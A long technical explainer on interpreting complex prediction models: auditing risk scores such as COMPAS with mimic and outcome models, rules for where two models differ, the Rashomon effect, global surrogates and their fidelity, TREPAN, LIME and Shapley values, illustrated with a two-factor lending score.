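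The method was first tested on scores whose workings were partly known. One was a formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input zero. Another was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves for the other eight, including race and sex, were flat, but the outcome model's were not, so those inputs contained information about risk that the score had left out.

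The results for COMPAS, the reoffending score, were more troubling. Prior convictions had similar effects on the score and the outcomes. But relative to the outcomes, COMPAS overestimated the risk for African Americans and women and underestimated it for white defendants and men. It also rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk although, judging by the outcomes, their risk was among the highest. The researchers noted that past discrimination may have biased the outcomes.

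The researchers offered one possible explanation for the disagreement over young defendants. When they added pair terms to the outcome model, very young age interacted strongly with sex, the severity of the charge and the length of stay. If COMPAS handles interactions badly, it may have to lower the risk scores of all young people to get some of them right. Other possible explanations they gave include too few cases, a deliberately simple rule for extreme ages, and inputs that the auditor lacks.

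The last of these is a serious possibility for COMPAS. The mimic model typically missed the COMPAS score by about two points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic model's training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of cases was probably not the main problem. These results and the correlated errors described earlier suggest that the public data lack something important, and that the COMPAS curves are less trustworthy than those for New York.

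The researchers used loans from the lender Lending Club that were issued from 2007 to 2011 and had reached the end of their term. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime housing crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the mimic model. Lending Club may have been updating its score cautiously, with a delay.

This finding depended on a term for a pair of factors, and single-factor curves could have missed it. In the two-factor score, for example, the interaction would be the complex model's mistake if real losses depended only on debt. A mimic model and an outcome model built from single-factor curves would then both be d, so they would match perfectly even though the score was wrong by 2dv for each applicant. *Function Trees* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison with a readable model that can represent interactions. It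 fits one such model to the outputs of an XGBoost ensemble and another to the original data, then compares their largest single-factor and interaction effects.

### Rules for where two models differ

When models make yes-or-no decisions, the analyst can look for rules that describe where the decisions differ. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues explain in *What Changed?* that this is useful when a business regularly retrains a model, because the new version may treat some segments differently even if its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

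*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) takes the direct approach. It labels each case "same" or "different", fits a small decision tree to the labels and turns each "different" branch into a rule. In the two-factor example, suppose the lender refuses everyone whose score is above 0. The complex model's score is (1 + 2v)d and the benchmark's is d, so the decisions differ exactly when 1 + 2v is negative. A tree can separate these cases with a single split at v = −0.5. The resulting rule identifies the quarter of applicants for whom the effect of debt reverses, but it does not show which model's score leads to each refusal. It also leaves out applicants with high debt and volatile incomes, who are refused under both models even though the two scores are far apart.

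Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, keep more of the context by approximating both models. Their joint surrogate tree begins with questions that apply to both models, each chosen as the split that best sorts the two models' outputs together. When one more question would reproduce either model's decisions in a branch, the tree divides into a separate subtree for each model. If an end point in one subtree overlaps an end point in the other and the two give different answers, the pair produces a rule.

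In the lending example, the benchmark's part of the tree would split only on debt, while the complex model's would split on debt and then on income volatility. Comparing the two parts gives two rules for where the models disagree. The complex model approves applicants with high debt and very stable incomes, whom the benchmark refuses, and it refuses applicants with low debt and very stable incomes, whom the benchmark approves.

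Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets, with trees at most six questions deep. Building a separate tree for each model and comparing them afterwards produced an average of 337 rules, and the joint tree produced 21. The joint tree's rules were about as precise but covered fewer of the disagreements. On census records, 18 rules covered 88% of the cases where a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree ensemble disagreed, and 96% of the cases they covered were real disagreements.

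The results for home equity loans were much worse. A gradient-boosted ensemble and a random forest disagreed on 17% of cases, but the rules found only 6% of these disagreements, and three-quarters of the cases they flagged were false alarms. Requiring readable rules was probably not the main obstacle, because an unreadable ensemble trained to predict the disagreements did even worse on a measure that combines missed disagreements and false alarms. When two models have similar accuracy, many of their disagreements may be cases near the cut-off, where a tiny difference in score changes the decision, and such disagreements have no simple description.

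In an advertising example, developers altered a model to reduce its overestimate of how many non-homeowners would respond to a campaign. The joint tree showed that, as a side effect, the altered model predicted responses from some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34 for whom the original had predicted none.

More recent work compares the models' explanations as well as their decisions. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) replaces one factor at a time with its average value, records how far each model's output falls, and subtracts one model's result from the other's. It also checks whether these differences add up to the actual difference in output. Across 45 comparisons of model versions, changes that should hardly matter, such as a different search method in a nearest-neighbour model, left the ten most important factors the same. Changes to a model's basic form shifted the importance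 of factors much more.

The adding-up check can reveal when the method has counted an interaction more than once. In the two-factor score, replacing debt with its average of 0 lowers the complex model's output by d + 2dv and the benchmark's by d. Replacing volatility lowers the complex model's output by 2dv and leaves the benchmark's unchanged. The method therefore assigns a difference of 2dv to each factor, or 4dv in total. This is twice the real disagreement because the method counts the interaction once for each factor, so the check fails.

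*VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe in words how two classifiers differ. Its descriptions remained accurate when the models were of the same type and differed only in training data. An analyst should still test these descriptions on held-out cases, as with any other rule.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A simple calculation shows why the supervisors warned against taking comfort from a close match. For an applicant with d = 0.5 and average volatility (v = 0), the complex model and the benchmark both give a score of 0.5. If the applicant's volatility rises to 0.5, the complex model's score doubles to 1 while the benchmark's stays at 0.5, so the models agreed only because the applicant's volatility happened to be average.

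Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence that two models use the same factors. Suppose again that f = d + 2dv is exactly right, and compare the benchmark g = d with another simple model, h = dv. Both have an average squared error of 0.44, so accuracy gives an analyst no reason to prefer one model's explanation over the other's. But g doesn't use volatility, while in h debt has no effect for someone with average volatility, and the two models' outputs are uncorrelated.

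Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder (*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, 2024). As a result of this effect, according to Rudin (2025) in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, an analyst cannot tell from a good fit which model generated the data. Correlated inputs make the problem worse, because a model can use one factor in place of another.

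The effect is easy to find in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models on each of 81 datasets. On one dataset, the same factor ranks first of 20 in importance in one model and eleventh in another, though the models are almost equally accurate. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), two models correctly classify one person as earning more than $50,000. Both use capital gains, but one also relies on age and the other on education.

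In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often models that make the same predictions rank factors differently. The study ranked factors by SHAP values, which average a factor's contribution over the orders in which someone could learn the factors. The rankings differed substantially in 35% of 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets. Tree models agreed with other tree models much more often than with linear ones. In one example, a tree ensemble and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high risk, but the ensemble's main factor is prior convictions and the regression's is age.

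"The same predictions" here means the same yes-or-no answers, so the probabilities can still differ. In the two-factor example with a cut-off of 0, the complex model and the benchmark give three-quarters of applicants the same decision, though their scores are almost never equal. If two models gave identical scores for every possible input, their SHAP values would be identical too. Some of the 35% therefore comes from score differences that don't change the yes-or-no answer, and the figure probably overstates how often models with matching scores would disagree about the factors.

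One response to the Rashomon effect is to measure a factor's importance across a whole class of models that fit well, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes. The paper notes that averaging the models into one ensemble may leave the same problem, since there may be many equally good ensembles. The most common method now, according to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), is to estimate the set of all nearly optimal models of a given type and report the range of the factor's importance across that set. If debt matters in every model in the set, the lender has good evidence that debt helps to predict default. To learn how much the lender's own complex model relies on debt, the analyst still has to study that model's outputs.

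## Fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs

The usual way to study a complex model's outputs is to fit a *global surrogate*, a simple model meant to approximate those outputs for all cases rather than for one. A global surrogate is easy to build, but it is harder to judge how closely it copies the complex model and what a copy of that quality can show.

### The procedure

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the method for car insurance pricing: training the complex model, running it on a new set of cases, and training a readable model to reproduce its predictions. The last steps are to measure how closely the readable model matches those predictions and to read the factors from it. A lender that already has a complex model can use the following procedure.

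1. Choose the cases. Past applicants are the natural choice. Because a surrogate needs no repayment records, the analyst can include applicants the lender refused, whom a benchmark has to leave out.
2. Run the complex model on every case and save the output. If the output is a probability, keep the probability (or its log-odds) rather than the decision. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label once someone rounds them to yes or no.
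3. Set aside some of the cases, perhaps a third, and fit the readable model to the outputs for the rest.
4. Run both models on the cases set aside and measure how closely the outputs match.
5. Read the surrogate's coefficients, curves or questions, and report them with the fidelity from step 4.

*Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, part of the documentation for the modelling software Driverless AI, gives an example of the last step. The surrogate is a decision tree fitted to the outputs of a model that predicts credit card default. The tree splits first on whether the customer paid the first month's bill on time, so this is probably the complex model's most important factor. Customers who paid the first two bills on time have the lowest predicted risk. A small group of customers who were late in the first and fifth months, and whose sixth payment fell below a certain amount, have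 the highest. The software displays the tree's typical error so that users can check how well it fits the complex model.

### Measuring fidelity

For a numerical output, the standard measure is R². If fᵢ is the complex model's output for case i, gᵢ is the surrogate's and f̄ is the complex model's average output, then

R² = 1 − Σ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The denominator is the error from predicting the complex model's average output for every case. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a surrogate no better than the average has an R² of 0. R² can be negative on unseen cases.

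The two-factor score, f = d + 2dv, has a variance of 7/9. Debt contributes 1/3 because it is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the interaction contributes 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. The best linear surrogate is g = d. Its error on each score is 2dv, which has a mean square of 4/9, so R² = 1 − (4/9)/(7/9) = 3/7, or about 0.43. The surrogate gives volatility a weight of zero, even though volatility determines whether debt raises or lowers the score. Adding the product dv as a third input raises R² to 1.

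For a model that makes decisions, the simplest measure is how often the surrogate makes the same decision. With a cut-off of 0, the linear surrogate does so in 75% of cases, as did the identical benchmark. The same formula has an R² of 0.43, which sounds worse than 75% agreement.

The share of matching decisions is especially misleading when one decision is rare. Suppose a complex model refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time but explains nothing. Suppose another surrogate refuses 40 applicants, 25 of whom the complex model also refuses. The two models disagree on 40 people, 15 refused only by the surrogate and 25 only by the complex model, so they agree 96% of the time. But the surrogate reproduces only half of the complex model's refusals (its recall), and only 62.5% of its own refusals match the complex model's (its precision).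 *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) reports recall and precision as well as agreement.

Another remedy is to compare the surrogate with a trivial predictor. Burger's skill score divides the surrogate's squared disagreement by that of a reference predictor, such as a constant, and subtracts the result from 1. R² is such a score, with the average as the reference. In the example, the surrogate makes 40 errors and the approve-everybody rule makes 50, so the same calculation gives a skill of only 0.2.

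Fidelity also depends on the complexity of the model being copied. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted surrogates to two neural networks that predicted a lender's risk scores. The surrogates typically missed the small network's outputs by 1.15 points and the large network's by about 1.7. The large network was harder to copy but predicted the risk scores better, with a typical error of 1.91 against the small network's 2.71.

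According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), studies that extract rules from tree ensembles usually compare the rules' accuracy on real outcomes and neglect fidelity, which is how well the rules match the ensemble. The paper also describes a check that compares the surrogate's ranking of the factors with the complex model's. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used open language models to explain closed ones, found that matching outputs do not guarantee matching factors.

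### What each kind of surrogate can represent

The form of the surrogate limits what an analyst can find with it. A linear surrogate gives each factor one coefficient, so it shows the average direction and size of an effect but not how the effect changes across the factor's values. An additive surrogate, such as an explainable boosting machine, fits a curve for each factor and can show effects that level off or reverse.

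Tan and colleagues tested whether such curves describe the network or only the data. They grouped some measurements, such as breathing rate, into bands and trained a network on them to predict deaths from pneumonia. They then fitted additive surrogates using only the original measurements. The curves had steps at the edges of the bands, so they reflected something specific to the network.

These additive surrogates are less accurate when factors interact. They missed the network's output by 0.07 to 0.08 on an invented formula that summed single-factor effects, and by 0.35 on a version with interactions. One of the added terms was the product of two factors that each ran from −1 to 1. It left the second factor's curve unchanged, just as the interaction in the two-factor score leaves volatility's curve flat.

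A tree surrogate can represent interactions, but it turns a smooth slope into steps because every case that reaches the same end point gets the same output. Analysts can also combine trees and linear models by using a tree to divide the cases into regions and fitting a separate linear model in each. These choices give the following results for the two-factor score.

| Surrogate | What the analyst reads | R² |
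|---|---|---|
| Linear | Slope on debt 1, on volatility 0 | 0.43 |
| One curve per factor | A straight line for debt, a flat one for volatility | 0.43 |
| Tree with four end points | Average score 1 for high debt and high volatility, −1 for low debt and high volatility, 0 for the rest | 0.64 |
| Linear model in each of two volatility bands | Slope on debt 0 in the lower band, 2 in the upper | 0.86 |
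| Linear model in each of four volatility bands | Slopes on debt −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.96 |
| Linear with a product term | d + 2dv | 1 |

Only the last two show that more debt lowers the score for applicants with the most stable incomes. With two volatility bands, R² is already 0.86, but debt appears to have no effect in the lower band because the positive and negative slopes within it cancel.

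A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the case. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a score above 0. This rule list reproduces every decision: if volatility is below −0.5 and debt is below 0, refuse; otherwise, if volatility is below −0.5, approve; otherwise, if debt is above 0, refuse; otherwise, approve. The list makes it obvious that the effect of debt reverses when volatility is below −0.5. It doesn't give anyone's score, though, so the analyst could not use it to tell a borderline refusal from a clear one.

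### TREPAN, a tree grown by querying a network

Surrogate trees go back at least to 1996, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. TREPAN needs no access to the network's internals, so it would work equally well on other complex models.

As an ordinary decision tree grows, each branch has fewer cases to learn from. One dataset in the TREPAN paper had 303 heart patients, and four levels of questions would leave about 19 in each branch, too few to choose the next question reliably. Before choosing a question, TREPAN gathers the real cases that reach the branch and adds artificial ones, consistent with the answers that lead there, until it has at least 1,000. The network then classifies each of them. TREPAN draws the value of each factor separately, so some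 artificial patients may combine values that no real patient would have.

The algorithm next expands the open branch with the highest score. It calculates the score by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 20% of cases reach a branch and the tree matches the network on 90% of them, the branch scores 0.02. If only 5% of cases reach another branch and the tree matches the network on 70% of them, that branch scores 0.015, so the algorithm expands the first one before it. The tree's questions can combine several conditions, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present.

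Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tried them on four datasets. The trees matched the network's classifications for 86% to 96% of unseen cases. They also predicted real outcomes better than trees trained directly on the data, although the difference on one dataset was not statistically significant. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and an ordinary tree 71.0%. In a task that involved recognising genes in DNA, the ordinary tree used 155 questions, while the TREPAN tree used 10 and was slightly more accurate. The artificial cases probably explain much of TREPAN's advantage, since it could use a thousand examples to choose even its last questions.

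### Size against fidelity

A limit of 15 questions is one way to keep a surrogate readable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the trade-off more generally, as choosing the surrogate g that minimises

misfit(g) + λ × size(g)

Here size might be the number of end points in a tree or of nonzero coefficients in a linear model, and λ is the penalty for each unit of size. If misfit is 1 − R² and λ is 0.01 per end point, a question should be added to a tree only if it raises R² by more than 0.01. The right value of λ depends on who will read the surrogate and how much time they have.

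The gain in fidelity from each extra question depends on the complex model. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) used trees with a linear model in each region. One test formula, x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ with every factor between −1 and 1, resembles the two-factor score but has a weaker interaction. A single linear model would have an R² of 0.85. Trees with about two regions reached 0.963 on unseen cases, and trees with about 16 regions reached 0.999. A reader of the larger trees has to compare about 16 linear models to learn about one product term.

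In another test, the interactions were abrupt changes in slope that occurred when a yes-or-no factor changed or another factor passed its average. Two of the four tree-growing methods needed only four regions, while the other two split on the wrong factor and produced larger trees with a worse fit. Tree size could also vary by chance. At one setting on the x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ formula, the same method produced between 5 and 16 regions over 100 repetitions. For smooth interactions, Herbinger and colleagues recommend at least trying an additive model with pair terms, which can describe the product of two factors in a single plot.

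*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes surrogates that must give the same output as the complex model for every input of interest. The rule list for the two-factor score meets this standard for decisions, and it is short because the score is simple. An exact copy of a 500-tree ensemble could easily be too large to read.

### When a close copy predicts badly

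A surrogate with high fidelity may still miss what makes the complex model accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this with neural networks that predict a number. It defines a network's *linearity score* as the R² between the network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. The two-factor score has a linearity score of 3/7.

For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a linear regression on the real outcomes, a neural network on the same outcomes, and a linear surrogate on the network's outputs. The regression is therefore a benchmark. The first two datasets gave these results:

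| Dataset | Linearity score | Benchmark's R² on outcomes | Network's R² on outcomes | Surrogate's R² on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, y = x sin x plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial data was a check on the measure. The curve x sin x has the same height at x and −x, so the best straight line through it is flat, and both linear models fail, as expected.

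In the insurance example, the surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, yet it predicted actual costs worse than a plain linear regression did. Eshbaugh argues that the network's advantage over the benchmark lies in the nonlinear part of its behaviour, which the surrogate drops. The surrogate missed only 8% of the variance, but even a loss that small can matter, because the network's whole advantage over the benchmark was nine percentage points of R².

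This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the benchmark. On any given set of cases, a least-squares regression on the outcomes has the smallest squared error of all linear formulas. A linear surrogate fitted to the same cases would match it if the network's errors had no linear trend, so the surrogate could do worse only by copying linear trends that the network got wrong. If such trends explained the whole gap of 0.11, they would make up most of the network's error, which was only 0.13 in total, and a simple correction could have removed them. That seems unlikely, so part of the gap may come from how the data were divided or the models fitted. The study gives no margin of error for this dataset.

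The third test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network only on homes in the middle 80% by income, then tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. In the middle group, the linearity score was about 0.65, and the surrogate's typical error was 0.72 against the network's 0.52. In the high-income group, the linearity score was almost the same, but the surrogate predicted prices better, with an error of 0.84 against the network's 0.93. The network was less accurate on incomes it had not seen in training, but the linearity score did not reflect this because it measures how closely the surrogate copies the network, not how accurate the network is.

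TREPAN's trees showed the opposite pattern, probably because the extra cases labelled by the network helped them. A linear regression gains less from extra cases because it estimates only a few coefficients and usually has enough data already.

### Using the surrogate and the benchmark together

The insurance example shows why an analyst should fit both kinds of simple model. The surrogate's fidelity of 0.92 would look reassuring to an analyst who had not fitted the benchmark. Fitting only the benchmark would show that the network was more accurate, but not which of its trends were wrong.

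If f is the complex model's output, b the benchmark's and g the surrogate's, the disagreement from the parallel run splits into two parts:

f − b = (f − g) + (g − b)

When g and b are both linear, f − g contains the complex model's curves and interactions, and g − b contains the differences between its linear trends and those in the outcomes. If the two-factor score is exactly right, g and b both equal d, so g − b is zero and the interaction accounts for the whole disagreement between f and b.

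The second part is easy to read from the coefficients. Suppose the benchmark's slope on debt is 1.0 and the surrogate's is 0.6. If the analyst fitted both by least squares to the same cases and inputs, the difference of 0.4 is exactly the slope on debt from a regression of the complex model's errors on those inputs. This means the complex model's scores rise too slowly with debt. *Distill-and-Compare* makes the same subtraction with curves. The analyst has to leave refused applicants out of the surrogate's data as well, even though the surrogate could use them, because otherwise a difference might reflect which applicants were in each dataset.

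### Reporting a surrogate of middling fidelity

R² has no agreed minimum, and how high it should be depends largely on the claim the analyst wants to make. The linear surrogate of the two-factor score has an R² of 0.43, which is enough to say that the score rises with debt on average across all applicants, but not that volatility is irrelevant or that debt raises the score of any particular applicant. When a surrogate leaves more than half the variance unexplained, a zero coefficient is very weak evidence that the complex model does not use a factor.

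A higher R² can still hide a segment where the surrogate fails. The surrogate with two volatility bands has an R² of 0.86 overall, but 0.92 among applicants with above-average volatility and zero among the rest. The typical error is the same in both groups, but scores in the lower-volatility group vary so little that the error is as large as the variation. Overall squared error is a weighted average of each group's squared error, as Burger notes, so a small group has little influence on it. If the average squared error is 0.02 for 98% of applicants and 0.5 for the other 2%, the overall figure is only 0.03.

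*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A lender could list the surrogate's fidelity by product, income band and length of credit history, and withhold its explanation wherever fidelity falls below a set level. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, in which a readable model makes the predictions in the regions where it does well and the complex model handles the rest. The designers can report the share of cases that the readable model decides.

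An analyst can also treat a surrogate's finding as a hypothesis and test it on the complex model. Tan and colleagues did this with a neural network trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Lenders often require a score to move in one direction as a factor increases, and FICO had suggested a direction for each of 16 factors. The surrogate's curves moved in the expected direction for 15 of them. For the other, the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, the predictions should have fallen but rose.

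To check, the researchers set this factor to a series of values for every applicant, left everything else unchanged and ran the network again. The predictions rose with the factor for 70% of applicants, which confirmed the average trend. For the other 30%, the predictions did not rise with the factor, so the surrogate's rising curve described them incorrectly.

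## Approximating the model around a single case

When a global surrogate describes some applicants incorrectly, the analyst can fit a new surrogate only to inputs close to one of them. This new surrogate is called a local approximation, and the weighted inputs it is fitted to are its neighbourhood. The result depends heavily on how the analyst chooses that neighbourhood.

### A straight line near one applicant

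An applicant with debt d = 0.5 and income volatility v = −0.8 has fairly high debt and a very steady income. The applicant's two-factor score, f = d + 2dv, is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, slightly safer than average. At this point the slope on debt is 1 + 2v = −0.6 and the slope on volatility is 2d = 1.0. The best linear surrogate for all applicants had slopes of 1 and 0, so for this applicant it gets the direction of debt's effect wrong and misses the effect of volatility.

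Now let a and b be changes in the applicant's debt and volatility. The score becomes exactly

f = −0.3 − 0.6a + b + 2ab

The local approximation is everything except the last term, and 2ab is its error. Suppose a and b each vary evenly between −h and h, so the neighbourhood is a square box around the applicant with half-width h. The linear part then has a variance of (0.36 + 1) × h²/3 = 0.4533h², and the error has a variance of 4 × (h²/3)² = 0.4444h⁴. The share of variance that the linear fit explains is

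R² = 0.4533 / (0.4533 + 0.4444h²)

This is 0.99 at h = 0.1, 0.80 at h = 0.5 and 0.50 at h = 1. A smaller box gives a closer fit because a smooth formula looks straight from close up. (The output of a tree ensemble moves in steps, so a very small box may contain no change at all.)

Volatility cannot go below −1, so when h exceeds 0.2 the box includes applicants who could not exist. The analyst can cut off that part, but then the box is no longer centred on the applicant, and the slopes change.

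| Half-width | R², whole box | Impossible inputs | Debt slope, possible inputs only | Volatility slope, possible inputs only | R², possible inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0% | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 30% | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| All applicants | – | – | 1.0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The slope on debt in the trimmed box turns positive once the half-width passes 0.8, even though the applicant and the score stay the same. A local slope therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the neighbourhood used to calculate it.

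### How LIME works

The best-known method of local approximation is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the complex model's outputs. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the complex model f, π gives each artificial input a weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Apart from the weights, this is the same trade-off between misfit and size as for a global surrogate. For a linear g, the misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors:

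L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an artificial input in the form the complex model reads, and z′ is the same input in a form meant for people. For a document, z′ lists which of the original words remain. For a photograph, it lists which patches remain visible.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Perturb the case. For a document, LIME deletes random words, and it repeats this a few thousand times.
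2. Run the complex model on every perturbation and record the output.
3. Give each perturbation the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is the *kernel width*.
4. Choose at most K factors with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, then fit those K factors by weighted least squares. Their coefficients are the explanation.

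Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbations to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

A local approximation can help an analyst find a flaw in a model that appears accurate. In one example, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers confirmed the problem by checking the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

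Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that if the complex model is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing it to the user, a first version of the acceptance tests developed in later work.

### What the settings change

The public LIME software treats tables of numbers differently from text, as Garreau and von Luxburg explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). By default, it divides each factor into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. To create an artificial applicant, it picks a bin at random for each factor and draws a value within that bin. It recodes each value as 1 if it falls in the same bin as the real applicant's value and 0 otherwise, and fits the linear model to these ones and zeros. Each coefficient therefore estimates how much the output changes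 when a factor lies in the applicant's bin instead of another bin, and should not be read as a slope.

For the two-factor score, the bin boundaries are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The applicant's volatility is in the lowest bin, and a debt of exactly 0.5 falls in the bin from 0 to 0.5. With the default settings and many samples, debt gets a coefficient of about +0.3 and volatility gets one just below zero. An analyst would probably conclude that debt is what makes this applicant risky, although a little more debt would lower the score and volatility has the larger slope.

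The kernel width is largely responsible. The default width grows with the square root of the number of factors, so an artificial applicant who differs from the real one in every bin still gets at least 40% of the maximum weight. The coefficient on debt turns negative only if the analyst sets the width below about 0.48, less than half the default. Garreau and von Luxburg also saw a coefficient change sign when they varied the width for a model trained on wine data. They still recommend wide kernels, because all the coefficients shrink to zero as the width does and are hard to predict at intermediate widths.

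Narrow kernels also require more samples, because they give most perturbations almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that is enough for LIME's coefficients to settle. It contains the term e^(4/σ²), so reducing the kernel width σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number by about 160,000. This is an upper bound, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the number needed still rises as the kernel narrows.

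The sampling distribution causes a different problem because the software draws each factor separately, so the samples lose any correlations in the training data. A lender's samples could include a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The complex model will score this person even though nothing in its training data constrained that score, and the surrogate then has to fit it.

Because LIME bins the features, applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, and nearly identical applicants on either side of a boundary can get very different ones. For example, if the applicant's debt rose from 0.50 to 0.51, the score would fall only from −0.300 to −0.306, but debt would move into the top bin and both LIME coefficients would triple.

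The number of bins can make a factor disappear from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when the complex model is linear, LIME's coefficient equals the true slope times the difference between the average value in the applicant's bin and the average across the other bins. For an applicant in the middle of an evenly spread factor, this difference is clearly nonzero with four bins but zero with five, because the applicant then falls in the central bin and the bins on either side balance. The coefficient is then zero however steep the slope is. In a test with ten factors, going from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero. Users can turn binning off in the software.

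K, the limit on the number of factors, matters most when several factors have similar effects. In the small box with h = 0.1, a limit of one factor would keep volatility and drop debt. R² would fall from 0.99 to 0.73, which still looks respectable, but the reader would not learn that debt affects this applicant's score.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so it matters whether the answer settles down as their number grows. It does. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients approach fixed values and derived formulas for them. With a very wide kernel and p bins, the coefficient on a factor approaches

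p/(p − 1) × (average output with the factor in the applicant's bin − average output overall)

where both averages run over the artificial inputs. For debt in the two-factor example, this is 4/3 × (0.25 − 0) = 0.33, and for volatility it is zero. The default result of about 0.3 and nearly zero is close to these values. So LIME's default explanation of this applicant is mostly a description of how the score behaves across all applicants.

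Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), covered a simpler version of the method that weights perturbations by their actual distance from the case. When the complex model is linear, factors it ignores get coefficients of zero, and each other coefficient is proportional to the model's slope on that factor, but the constant of proportionality differs from factor to factor. The researchers tried the formula 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight irrelevant factors added. The coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second factor disappeared from the explanation. They conclude that users should not infer much from the size of a coefficient.

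In the default software, this failure cannot happen with a linear model because the width does not affect the coefficients, but the choice of bins can still remove a factor. Both analyses also found that the surrogate's output for the case itself generally differs from the complex model's. This is unavoidable with bins, since everyone in the same set of bins gets the same surrogate while their actual scores vary.

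### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) keeps LIME's weighted regression but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here they divide the gap between the applicant's score and the average score among the factors.

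Let F(S) be the average output when the factors in group S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. With M factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i, so the sum is an average over orderings.

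For the applicant with d = 0.5 and v = −0.8, the average score is 0 with nothing known, 0.5 with only debt known and 0 with only volatility known. With both known, the score is −0.3. Debt adds 0.5 if it comes first and subtracts 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, +0.1. Volatility adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 0.8 if it comes second, so its value is −0.4. The two values sum to −0.3, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score with nothing known.

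The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only contributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The values add up to the gap, a missing factor gets zero, and a factor's value never falls if the model changes so that the factor adds at least as much as before in every combination. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights break the first or third condition.

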